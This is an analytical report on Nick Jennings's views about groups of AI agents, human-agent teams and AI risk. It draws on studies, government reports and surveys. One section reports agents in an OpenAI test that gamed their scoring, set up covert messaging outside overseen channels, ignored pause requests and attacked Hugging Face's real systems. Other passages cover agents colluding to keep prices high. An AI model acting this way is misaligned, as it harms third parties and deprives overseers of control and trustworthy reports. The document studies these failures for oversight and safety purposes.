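To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They trained one copy further on the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian practice of moving left. A different model described each road scene, and the two copies decided what to do. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before the extra training and in 31 of 40 after it.

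Each trained model could have passed a driving test in its own country, so the failures came from combining them. This is good evidence that checking agents one at a time is not enough. It is weaker evidence that groups are unpredictable, because anyone who knew about the two kinds of training would have expected trouble. GPT-3.5 is also old by 2026 standards, and the drivers had no chance to agree on which side of the road to use.

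Better models will probably reduce failures of this kind, as Hammond and colleagues expect, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. The researchers are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. An agent that serves its owner more skilfully may also be better at exploiting other agents, or at colluding with a competitor to keep prices high. This partly supports what Jennings says about progress too, since cleverer agents would not remove these problems and could make them worse.

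The Australian government has reached a similar view. It commissioned a study from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published a summary in August 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) starts from the premise that a system of safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable itself. The study considers three situations, each giving an organisation less control than the last: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

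One of the summary's examples comes from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list had existed and that something had recently damaged it. They all stopped their work to try to recover it, and kept trying even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

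This is a better example of unpredictability than the driving experiment. Language models were well known to invent things, so a tester could have foreseen the original mistake. It would have been much harder to foresee that one empty file would persuade the whole group. But this is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

Another example in the summary involves no false information. Two sellers' agents watch each other's prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches it, and both learn that neither will undercut the other. They can keep prices high this way without exchanging messages or being told to by either seller.

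The Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the risks "entirely new" in one place but elsewhere says that none of the failures is entirely new and that agents mainly make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch. The second description is better, because human sellers also match each other's prices and human committees also search for documents that never existed. The suggested controls are familiar too. They include fixed formats for the messages agents use to hand over work, an agent to keep the group on task, and tight limits on what an agent may do. These correspond closely to the three remedies in Jennings's 2000 article.

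### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In his September article, Jennings illustrates his warning with a recent event, which he describes as an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He writes that thousands of collaborating agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and got around the "deliberately weakened" security controls meant to contain them. Two detailed accounts of the event had come out on 26 August 2026, one of them by OpenAI. The other was by two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all.

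In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

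Jennings is right about the number of messages, but "thousands" is too high a count of the agents that collaborated. His word "experiment" fits the test OpenAI was running but not the attack, because Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part, and the agents got into its working systems and obtained some private data.

His remark about weakened controls is the most misleading part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions sold to the public, so that the company could measure what they could do. But OpenAI had not deliberately weakened the barriers meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, and it had tightened some of them only days earlier. A reader of Jennings's version could conclude that ordinary containment would have stopped the agents, but the containment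 failed.

The details of this case strengthen Jennings's broader warning, although he writes that they matter less than the warning itself. Nobody told the agents to form a group, but they divided up the work, asked each other for help and developed signals for telling others to wait or stop. One agent became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in trials to get information for the rest. The losing programs in the 2004 contest made a similar sacrifice, but their designers had programmed them to do so.

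David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is almost exactly Jennings's term, and it is a reasonable description, although the agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

They also wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and they had found a way to produce the right answers early on, so days of elaborate work, including the attack, did nothing to raise their scores. As with the missing contact list, a mistaken assumption had spread through the group, which organised its efforts around it.

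Some of this could have been predicted. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. So part of the failure was a lack of communication between people.

Some of the causes also lay in the individual agents. OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. Cheating to get a better score and persisting with a task that seems impossible can both appear in an agent working alone, while unauthorised communication and taking on goals from other agents need a group. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Better training of individual agents, or a way for them to give up, might have prevented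 much of what followed. But a study of one agent would not have revealed the division of labour or the scale of the attack.

The numbers are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have. They also depended on OpenAI for access and data, though they took no payment from it apart from free use of its models. These limits affect the exact counts more than the main finding, since OpenAI's own account also describes an unplanned group of agents working together to attack another company.

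### Do several agents do better than one?

The incident has some bearing on progress as well as prediction, because the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. To find out whether organising agents is generally a good way to improve results, researchers need to compare groups with single agents under equal conditions. Many early comparisons gave the group more computing power, different instructions or better tools, so it was hard to tell what had caused the improvement.

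Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for these differences by giving every system the same instructions, tools and total computing budget for a given task. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work.

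The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. A centralised team had a lead agent that directed the others and checked their work. In a decentralised team, the agents messaged each other directly. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but its agents could also message each other directly.

The results varied widely by task. A centralised team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, and a decentralised team did 9.2 per cent better on web browsing. On planning, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. These are relative changes, so if a single agent solved 40 tasks out of 100, a gain of 80.8 per cent would mean solving about 72, and a loss of 70 per cent would mean solving 12.

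Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Several agents can study different parts of a company's finances at once, and a lead agent can then combine their findings. In a plan, though, each step depends on the ones before it. A single agent has the whole history, but members of a team have to summarise it for each other and lose information in the process. They also share a fixed computing budget, and their messages use up some of it.

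Checking also made a large difference. Independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, whose lead agent could catch mistakes before combining the work, multiplied them 4.4 times. This supports Jennings's view that organisation matters, since how well the same models performed depended heavily on how the researchers arranged them.

Other results are less favourable to him. Adding agents tended to make things worse once a single agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more of today's tasks, which will weaken the case for using teams on them. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research by Gao and others, who found that teams lose much of their advantage as the underlying models improve. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, more capable models achieved higher average scores under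 all five arrangements, so the teams improved as well as the single agents.

The 45 per cent figure describes a pattern in six sets of tasks and may not hold for others. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. It was better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations the researchers held back for testing.

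A later study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), looked at agents that have to deal with a user while they work, which earlier comparisons had left out. The researchers published their plan before running the tests, so that they could not change the question to suit the results. They concluded that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design, meaning that a developer who wants to use several agents to serve a user should first show that one would not do as well.

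These studies test only part of what Jennings has in mind. In each, all the agents on a team work on the same task, and the developer can choose between one agent and several. When agents have different owners, there will be several whether or not a single agent would be more efficient. A bank, for example, will not let a borrower's agent decide whether to approve the mortgage. Jennings's argument is strongest in such cases, and Kim and colleagues' results do not count against it there.

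### Where the next breakthrough might come from

Others share Jennings's high expectations for groups of AI agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Two of them had made a similar case in March in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), rejecting the common picture of a single enormous mind that keeps improving itself. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, published in Time, Giansiracusa (2026) also places the frontier of AI in what a colony of models can accomplish together.

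This shows that the idea has become popular, but it adds little evidence. The two Google essays share two authors, and their argument, like Jennings's, relies heavily on comparisons with evolution or human history. The comparison with history is imperfect because AI models improve substantially from one year to the next. The human brain changed little during the few thousand years in which people built cities, laws and markets, so most of the progress had to come from better organisation. Organisation may still matter more for AI, but we can't tell from human history, because it includes no society whose members were becoming more intelligent so quickly.

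In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running many agents in parallel is a good way to solve a lot of problems quickly but a poor way to solve harder ones. He finds that on hard problems the benefit of each additional agent shrinks very fast and may disappear.

If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, and ten agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. But attempts by ten copies of the same model are not independent. If the copies all lack the same idea, the tenth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Even when one agent succeeds, the group still has to recognise which answer is right.

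Naam asks whether millions of copies of today's models could make AI improve itself at an explosive rate, and he extrapolates from small experiments to groups of up to a billion agents. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion. Jennings is more interested in agents that know different things and work for different people, so Naam's argument is a serious objection to the boldest version of the claim about progress, but not to the idea that agents with different owners need good rules for dealing with each other.

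In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This is the most striking recent achievement that people credit to a group of agents. According to the introduction to Naam's article on the blog Noahpinion, many people attribute the result to a large swarm of them. That would fit the findings of Kim and colleagues, at least for the parts that agents can work on separately. Many agents could try different approaches to a proof, and others could check the steps.

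It is still poor evidence that organisation was the decisive factor. The attribution is second-hand, and the system included a new model that OpenAI had not released. Separating the two causes would require testing the same problem on a single copy of the new model, with the same total amount of computation, and on a similar swarm built on an older model. Without that comparison, smarter agents could equally explain the result.

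The same difficulty affects the Hugging Face incident. The agents achieved more together than they could have alone, but most of the activity came from one highly capable and unusually persistent model. A thousand copies of a much weaker model might have found the same way to communicate but had nothing useful to share. According to the introduction to Naam's article, the underlying models are improving steadily with or without swarms. Better models and better organisation seem to depend on each other. This fits Jennings's milder statement that the two are equally important, but his prediction that the next breakthrough "will not come from smarter agents" looks like an overstatement.

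## What role does he want people to have alongside AI agents?

Jennings wants people to work in teams with agents, leading in some situations and taking direction in others. In his August 2026 essay, he writes that the most successful systems he worked on never removed people from the process. In his view, people bring judgement, experience, accountability and an understanding of context, while agents bring speed, persistence, scale and the ability to process huge amounts of information. He thinks the two together can achieve what neither could do effectively alone.

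His own research on disaster response gives this some support. But a large review of experiments by other researchers found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

### Control that changes hands

In 2014 Jennings and six colleagues proposed the human-agent collective, a team of people and software agents in which either may take the lead as the situation changes. In most earlier systems, designers decided in advance whether the person or the software was in charge. For example, a driver chooses whether to follow a route-planning program's advice, but waits while a self-parking car steers.

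Control in a collective can pass between people and agents during a single job, which the researchers call flexible autonomy. In one of their examples, rescue workers send a team of drones to photograph an area, with orders not to disturb anyone until they have finished. The drones may still ask for help if they have to manoeuvre in a tight space to get a view of a building, or interrupt if they find something important. Later, the coordinators may see that the planning agents are giving tired responders too much work, because software is poor at judging fatigue. The coordinators can then change the plan themselves.

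People and agents also form a team for one task, then break it up and join others, whereas the set of agents in Jennings's industrial systems of the 1990s stayed much the same. In 2014, methods for coordinating such changing teams had handled only tens of members, but the researchers expected collectives to need hundreds or thousands. The methods also tended to assume that everyone had complete and accurate information about the team. Another problem is that people generally prefer stable teams of colleagues they trust.

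Volunteers can also refuse to take part, so a collective has to give them a reason to join. The winning team in a red balloon hunt run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, rewarded people for finding balloons and for recruiting others to look. The MyHeartMap Challenge used essentially the same scheme, but appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart attack patients, and it attracted very few volunteers. Designers therefore can't assume that an incentive that worked once will work for a different group or cause.

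Finally, a collective needs to record the provenance of its information, meaning where each item came from, who or what handled it, and how. Without that record, people can't easily tell whether a bad decision began with a person, a sensor or an agent.

### From public reports to a rescue plan

*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which Jennings co-wrote, describes HAC-ER, a system built on these ideas. HAC-ER first uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to pick out the most important information in large streams of reports from the public and from trusted organisations.

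Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be lies. During a crowdsourcing effort in Haiti, some people gave false information about the size or condition of their settlements to influence where aid went. Statistical methods can reduce the damage by estimating how reliable each contributor is.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain road is blocked. A typical contributor reports a blockage 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent when there isn't. A report is four times as likely if the road is blocked, so the first one raises the probability from 10 to about 31 per cent. A second independent report raises it to 64 per cent, and a third to 88 per cent. A report from someone who reports at random doesn't change the probability, because it is equally likely whether or not the road is blocked. As with the witnesses in TRAVOS, the calculation is wrong if the reports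 are not independent, for example when three people repeat the same rumour.

The next stage is to send out drones. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings (2021) describe how people and machines share this work. The drones take pictures, which people and image-recognition software label together. Other people pick out places that need food, and planning agents help them divide the deliveries among a second group of drones. These drones plan their own routes, but may have to revise them with their human operators.

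HAC-ER also plans tasks for responders on the ground. In the 2014 design for this kind of system, responders say when they are available, what equipment they have and which jobs they would like to do. They can accept the proposed plan, make a small change such as adding a stop, or argue that it has left out something more important. The agents then replan, and the process repeats until everyone agrees.

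People can overrule the agents at several points. Responders can object before the work starts, operators can take direct control of a drone when it needs finer handling, and coordinators can change the plan while the teams are carrying it out.

HAC-ER tracks provenance throughout. If a food parcel goes to an empty building, an investigator can work back from the drone's route to the choice of target, then to the label on the photograph and the person or program that supplied it. The record can also show which other deliveries relied on that person's labels. It may have gaps, because software can't easily capture everything people do. A large system also produces more data than anyone can read.

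### What the trials found about who should lead

The researchers tested the parts of HAC-ER individually. Two studies of simulated disasters gave the most useful results for judging Jennings's view. In both, he and his colleagues varied how people and a planning agent worked together.

In one study, a scheduling agent replaced the team leader and let several responders choose the actions they preferred, which could lead to poor choices for the team as a whole. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, the agent did not understand the responders' constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences of their choices.

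For example, suppose two jobs each need one medic and one driver. The medic on the farther job is tired and reasonably asks to switch to the nearer one. If the agent agrees, the nearer job has two medics and the farther one has none, so the team can finish only the nearer job.

In the HAC-ER research, a person acted as a go-between for the agent and the responders. This arrangement could achieve the best performance, and it beat an all-human team. If a medic's request would leave another job without a medic, the go-between can notice this and refuse the request or find a replacement.

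These findings are more specific than Jennings's general statement about what people and agents bring. Giving more people a say made things worse in one study, while putting one person between the agent and the team helped in the other. This suggests that a person's position in a team matters as much as having people in it. The evidence is limited because the 2021 paper reports which arrangement did best but not by how much, and the researchers were testing systems they had designed themselves.

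### What makes a partnership trustworthy

By 2021 Jennings and two colleagues thought the original idea of a collective did not deal with the ethics of reducing people's control or tracking what they do, or explain how a team should handle human or machine failures. They therefore set a higher standard, a trustworthy partnership, in which people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and be held accountable for what they do.

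Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that designers need to work on six things:

- systems that keep learning from people without making both sides more biased
- dependable records of data and decisions
- roles and working relationships that suit the people and the machines
- ways to check a whole team, including simulations and tools that explain its behaviour
- incentives that lead members to act in ways that benefit society
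- accurate models of what the participants want, so that the results are fair and efficient

The first of these is harder than it sounds. Suppose a security guard uses a program that picks out possible intruders on camera, and the guard is more suspicious of young men. The program treats his decisions as correct and learns to flag young men more often. He then sees more alerts about them, which seems to confirm his suspicion. Correcting the original training data would not solve the problem, because the guard keeps supplying new data with the same bias.

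Checking a whole team is also difficult. Engineers usually test software by comparing its output with a known right answer, but nobody can list every situation a team might face when its machines keep learning and its people get tired. The paper recommends simulating the team in many conditions and letting users ask what would happen if something changed. This could reveal some failures in advance, though the simulation will be unreliable if its assumptions about how people behave are wrong.

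One of the paper's two invented stories shows why having a person approve everything isn't a complete answer. Sarah's digital assistant, Alice, arranges a meeting with George's assistant, Bob. Alice lists coffee shops owned by its manufacturer first, and Bob accepts the top one. George dislikes that company and has to change the booking. Bob could have avoided the problem by checking with George, but an assistant that checks every decision soon becomes annoying and saves little time. The right amount of checking depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

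In the Royal Academy of Engineering's interview *Professor Nick Jennings FREng FRS*, Jennings says too little research has been done on how AI can work better with people. He complains that people have to adapt to rigid computers, and wants computers to become better collaborators and advisers.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best general test of this hope. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many separate studies, and MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, described it as the first large-scale one on the subject. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. These contained 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and gave 370 measurements of how people and AI together compared with people alone and AI alone.

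The researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the combination had a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss that chance is unlikely to explain. Compared with people alone, the combination had a g of 0.64, a medium to large gain. So AI usually helped people do better, but on average using whichever of the two was stronger would have been better still.

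The results varied widely around the average. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team's experiments show both patterns, using the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds in photographs |
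|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI advice | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation for the hotel reviews shows how hard that judgement is. Each review is either fake or genuine, so when the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI will be right about 33 of those. A person who always deferred to the AI would settle 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly and score 73 per cent overall, so the person would have to do better than that to add anything. The actual overall score of 69 per cent implies that people settled only about 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly.

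This is a problem for Jennings's view as AI improves. If agents become better than people at more tasks, adding a person will lower the score in more cases. Human judgement would then help only where the person still knew something the agent did not and could recognise when it mattered.

The type of task also made a difference. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.27. When the task was to create something, such as text or an image, they did better, with a g of 0.19. This gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 measurements, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. About 85 per cent of the measurements came from decisions and about 10 per cent from creative work, so the overall average mostly describes people taking advice from AI about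 a choice.

Jennings could fairly reply that his human-agent collectives work differently, because they give different parts of the job to whoever is better at them. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so both did the whole task. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance as his designs do. Together they had a g of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. None of the experiments tested changing the division of work during the job.

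He has a second reply, which is that the meta-analysis leaves out tasks that only people and AI together can do. It includes only tasks that each could attempt alone, because the researchers needed both scores for comparison. Jennings has the omitted tasks in mind when he talks about achieving what neither could alone. For example, a few rescue workers could not map a whole city in an hour without drones, and the drones could not decide what to do about a frightened family that refused to leave its house.

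The HAC-ER result partly meets the stricter test, because the arrangement with a go-between did best overall and the earlier study had found problems when the agent dealt with responders directly. Beating a team of people shows only that the agent helped, which was also true of the average system in the meta-analysis. The agent always had people to carry out its plans, so the trials did not include a team of machines working alone.

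The meta-analysis casts some doubt on one of the remedies in the 2021 paper. Explaining the AI's answer, or showing how confident it was, made no significant difference to the combined performance. This result does not rule out the explanations Ramchurn and colleagues want, which would cover how a whole team might behave and what could go wrong. But it does mean designers should test whether an explanation helps people make better decisions.

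The experiments also ended before large language models became the usual basis for agents, so they are poor evidence about people who direct agents that act on their own. The 2025 negotiation competition, which Vaccaro also led, is closer to that situation, but participants gave all their instructions in advance, so it could not show whether stepping in during the talks would have improved the results.

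### Can one person supervise thousands of agents?

A person supervising AI agents can be "in the loop", taking part directly in the work, for example by choosing a drone's target. They can also be "on the loop", which means they are in charge but let the agents work and step in when necessary. Only being on the loop is practical with thousands of fast agents, and even that has limits.

Suppose one person supervises 1,000 agents, each agent refers one question an hour, and each question takes half a minute to answer. The supervisor would get more than eight hours of work every hour. If the agents referred only a tenth as many questions, the supervisor could just about keep up, with ten minutes an hour left for everything else. But the agents would have to choose which questions to ask, and an agent that is confident and wrong may not ask any.

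The 2021 paper's other invented story describes this kind of failure. After an earthquake in Italy, David controls a swarm of 1,000 small drones from a tablet while his colleague Tom drives around the area. David learns from a warning light that a fire has broken out and that the swarm has lost a third of its drones there. Tom had asked the swarm to scout the area for him, but he says the loss isn't his fault. The swarm went into danger without David's approval, and he can't tell whose decision was responsible.

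Ramchurn and colleagues say the swarm should ideally have predicted what it would do and let Tom judge the risk. They also think a larger team, with more control and a better view of the swarm, would probably do better in such situations. These researchers want a few people to be able to direct many machines, but their view of larger teams suggests that the number of supervisors may have to grow with the number of agents, at least when the work is dangerous.

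Adding people won't help if they stop paying attention. The same paper mentions drivers of partly automated cars who trusted the car so much that they slept or watched videos and missed its emergency alerts. It also cites the crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew struggled to interpret the aircraft's data and to fly it without automated help. A supervisor who rarely steps in gets little practice at it, and may have only seconds to understand what has gone wrong.

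Jennings's trials could not settle how people cope at such a scale, but they offer some guidance about where to put a person. The go-between in HAC-ER dealt with the plan for the whole team and did not have to watch every action. A supervisor of 1,000 agents could similarly set the goals, approve changes to the overall plan and require permission for anything that can't be undone. Larger trials would be needed to test whether this works, preferably with some of the agents failing without warning.

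In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in six days. At half a minute each, one person would need about 73 eight-hour working days to read them. The outside investigators used AI to read them, and anyone supervising a group of that size as it worked would probably need to do the same. The supervisor would then depend on a second set of agents, which might miss the same things as the first.

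Provenance records would help an investigator afterwards, but only if the agents use channels that the system records. HAC-ER's designers decided how its parts would exchange information, but at OpenAI, a supervisor who relied on records of the approved channels would have missed the agents' messages to each other.

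## How serious does he think the risks of AI are?

Jennings expects AI to do more good than harm, provided people develop it responsibly. He takes misuse, job losses and unpredictable groups of agents seriously, but he thinks talk of human extinction is overdone. His overall judgement has changed little since ChatGPT appeared, though he now stresses a different danger.

### What he has said, and when

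In the undated Royal Academy of Engineering interview, Jennings says AI will be "positive for society" overall and hopes it will help with climate change, health and productivity. His main fear is that people will use it to do harm, for example in cyberattacks. He also complains that public debate is "overly doom laden", citing claims that AI is extremely powerful and frightening, will take everyone's job and may end humanity. He says these are "not the views of many in the field". The interview discusses ChatGPT, so it cannot be earlier than November 2022.

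In his interview with Big Think, also undated, he expresses a similar view. He expects AI to bring a net benefit, but thinks some uses should be off limits and others need controls.

Loughborough University's *Is Artificial Intelligence a threat to your job?* (2025), a statement on his Vice-Chancellor's blog dated 20 May 2025, presents AI as a possible boost to productivity and growth, but also mentions its "potentially negative impact on jobs" and calls on schools, universities and employers to adapt. This is more cautious about work than the Academy interview, but the two are compatible, since a person can doubt that AI will take every job and still expect it to take some. Loughborough University's web page *Nick Jennings* has a longer, undated version of the statement.

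In his September 2026 article on artificial societies, Jennings rejects predictions of both utopia and catastrophe. He asks for caution in building large groups of agents but does not call for a halt.

In the Academy interview, Jennings fears harm from people who set out to misuse AI. In the September article, harm can arise even when every agent does what its designer intended. Only his emphasis has changed, because he had described the drawbacks of unpredictable groups of agents in 2000, and in the Academy interview he already wanted more discussion of interacting systems.

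Jennings rejects both extremes, but he gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe in the Academy interview or his 2026 essays, so it is hard to tell where he stands between them. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in ten can both say they don't expect a catastrophe, yet they would probably want very different precautions.

### How many researchers fear extinction?

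His claim about the field is the easiest of his early statements to check, because researchers have surveyed AI specialists about extinction several times. The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals.

Respondents were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The phrase also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Different respondents received different versions of the question.

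| Cause named in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When the question set a time limit, the mean answer was 14.4 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

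Whether this contradicts Jennings depends on what "may" means in the claim he was objecting to, that AI "may even spell the end of humanity". If it means extinction is the likely outcome, he is right that most researchers disagree. If it means extinction is a real possibility, his statement is wrong, because the typical respondent gave it a chance of about one in twenty.

He could have known this at the time. The same research group had surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and their median answer was also 5 per cent.

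The survey does support his general optimism. About 68 per cent of respondents thought that AI more capable than people was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Many of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent or more.

These figures are estimates, not measurements of the risk. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so its probability should not be higher than that of all of them together. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice the median for all of them, which suggests that people gave rough impressions and that the wording influenced them. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted replied, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

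Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a more recent but much smaller survey, found that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Jennings does not fit neatly into either group, because he has spent his career on agents but expects people to share control with them. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so they don't measure researchers' current views.

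### Is ChatGPT like predictive text?

In the Academy interview, Jennings calls ChatGPT very impressive but says "at its core" it works similarly to predictive text on a phone. He warns that its fluent conversation can make people believe it understands them as another person would.

This is a reasonable description of how a language model produces text. Both predict what comes next, though a language model uses far more of the earlier text. Models still worked in broadly this way in 2026.

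The comparison with a phone keyboard is a poor guide to what such a process can achieve. After a model's initial training, developers train it further on particular kinds of task, let it work through intermediate steps before answering, and connect it to software that carries out its instructions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. By September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

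Like Jennings, other experts misjudged the pace of AI progress. In a note on OpenAI's o3 in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

Some of Jennings's caution was still warranted in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they could do very difficult work but had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long task. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether these systems understand anything.

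For judging risk, though, the dispute matters less than Jennings's remark might suggest, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage whether or not they understood what they were doing. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2025 that AI may never "mean" to cause harm, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to do so. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reports that he was concerned about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, and that he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

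### One all-knowing system or many?

In his third early statement, which has held up best, he said he expected many AI systems that would cooperate, coordinate and compete, each with partial knowledge of particular people, resources or organisations. He said public discussion often assumed that one "monolithic and omniscient" AI would do everything for everyone, which he thought unlikely.

By 2026, no single AI system dominated. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Companies were also building agents to work with other firms' agents, for example through Google's Agent2Agent protocol.

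But there are far fewer underlying models than agents. A bank's agent and a borrower's agent may have different information and instructions but make the same mistakes because they use the same model. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on this kind of problem, which it calls "single points of failure". One chatbot may also now write a user's letters, plan their holidays, check their code and give them medical advice. That is closer to the all-purpose assistant Jennings doubted than his forecast suggests, although several companies sell such chatbots.

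If his forecast of a world with many AI systems is right, a single machine is less likely to become cleverer than everyone and take over. That would not rule out a disaster caused by many systems acting together, which is closer to what he warned about in 2026.

### His part in the International AI Safety Report

Since 2024 Jennings has advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, the best-known international assessment of AI risk. It covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The report began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the government's notice on the report's procedures, the countries there agreed to support a scientific report, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work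 on neural networks.

Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report. A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio. The team had full control of the content and made no specific policy recommendations. It aimed to help governments with what it called the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

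The Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report* consists of people nominated by governments and by the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the government's membership notice, its members advise Bengio on the report's content and promote the findings at home. Nominees need not be AI researchers. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described his role as a conduit to the country's experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*. The British member was Dame Angela McLean for the 2024 edition and Chris Johnson for the 2025 edition.

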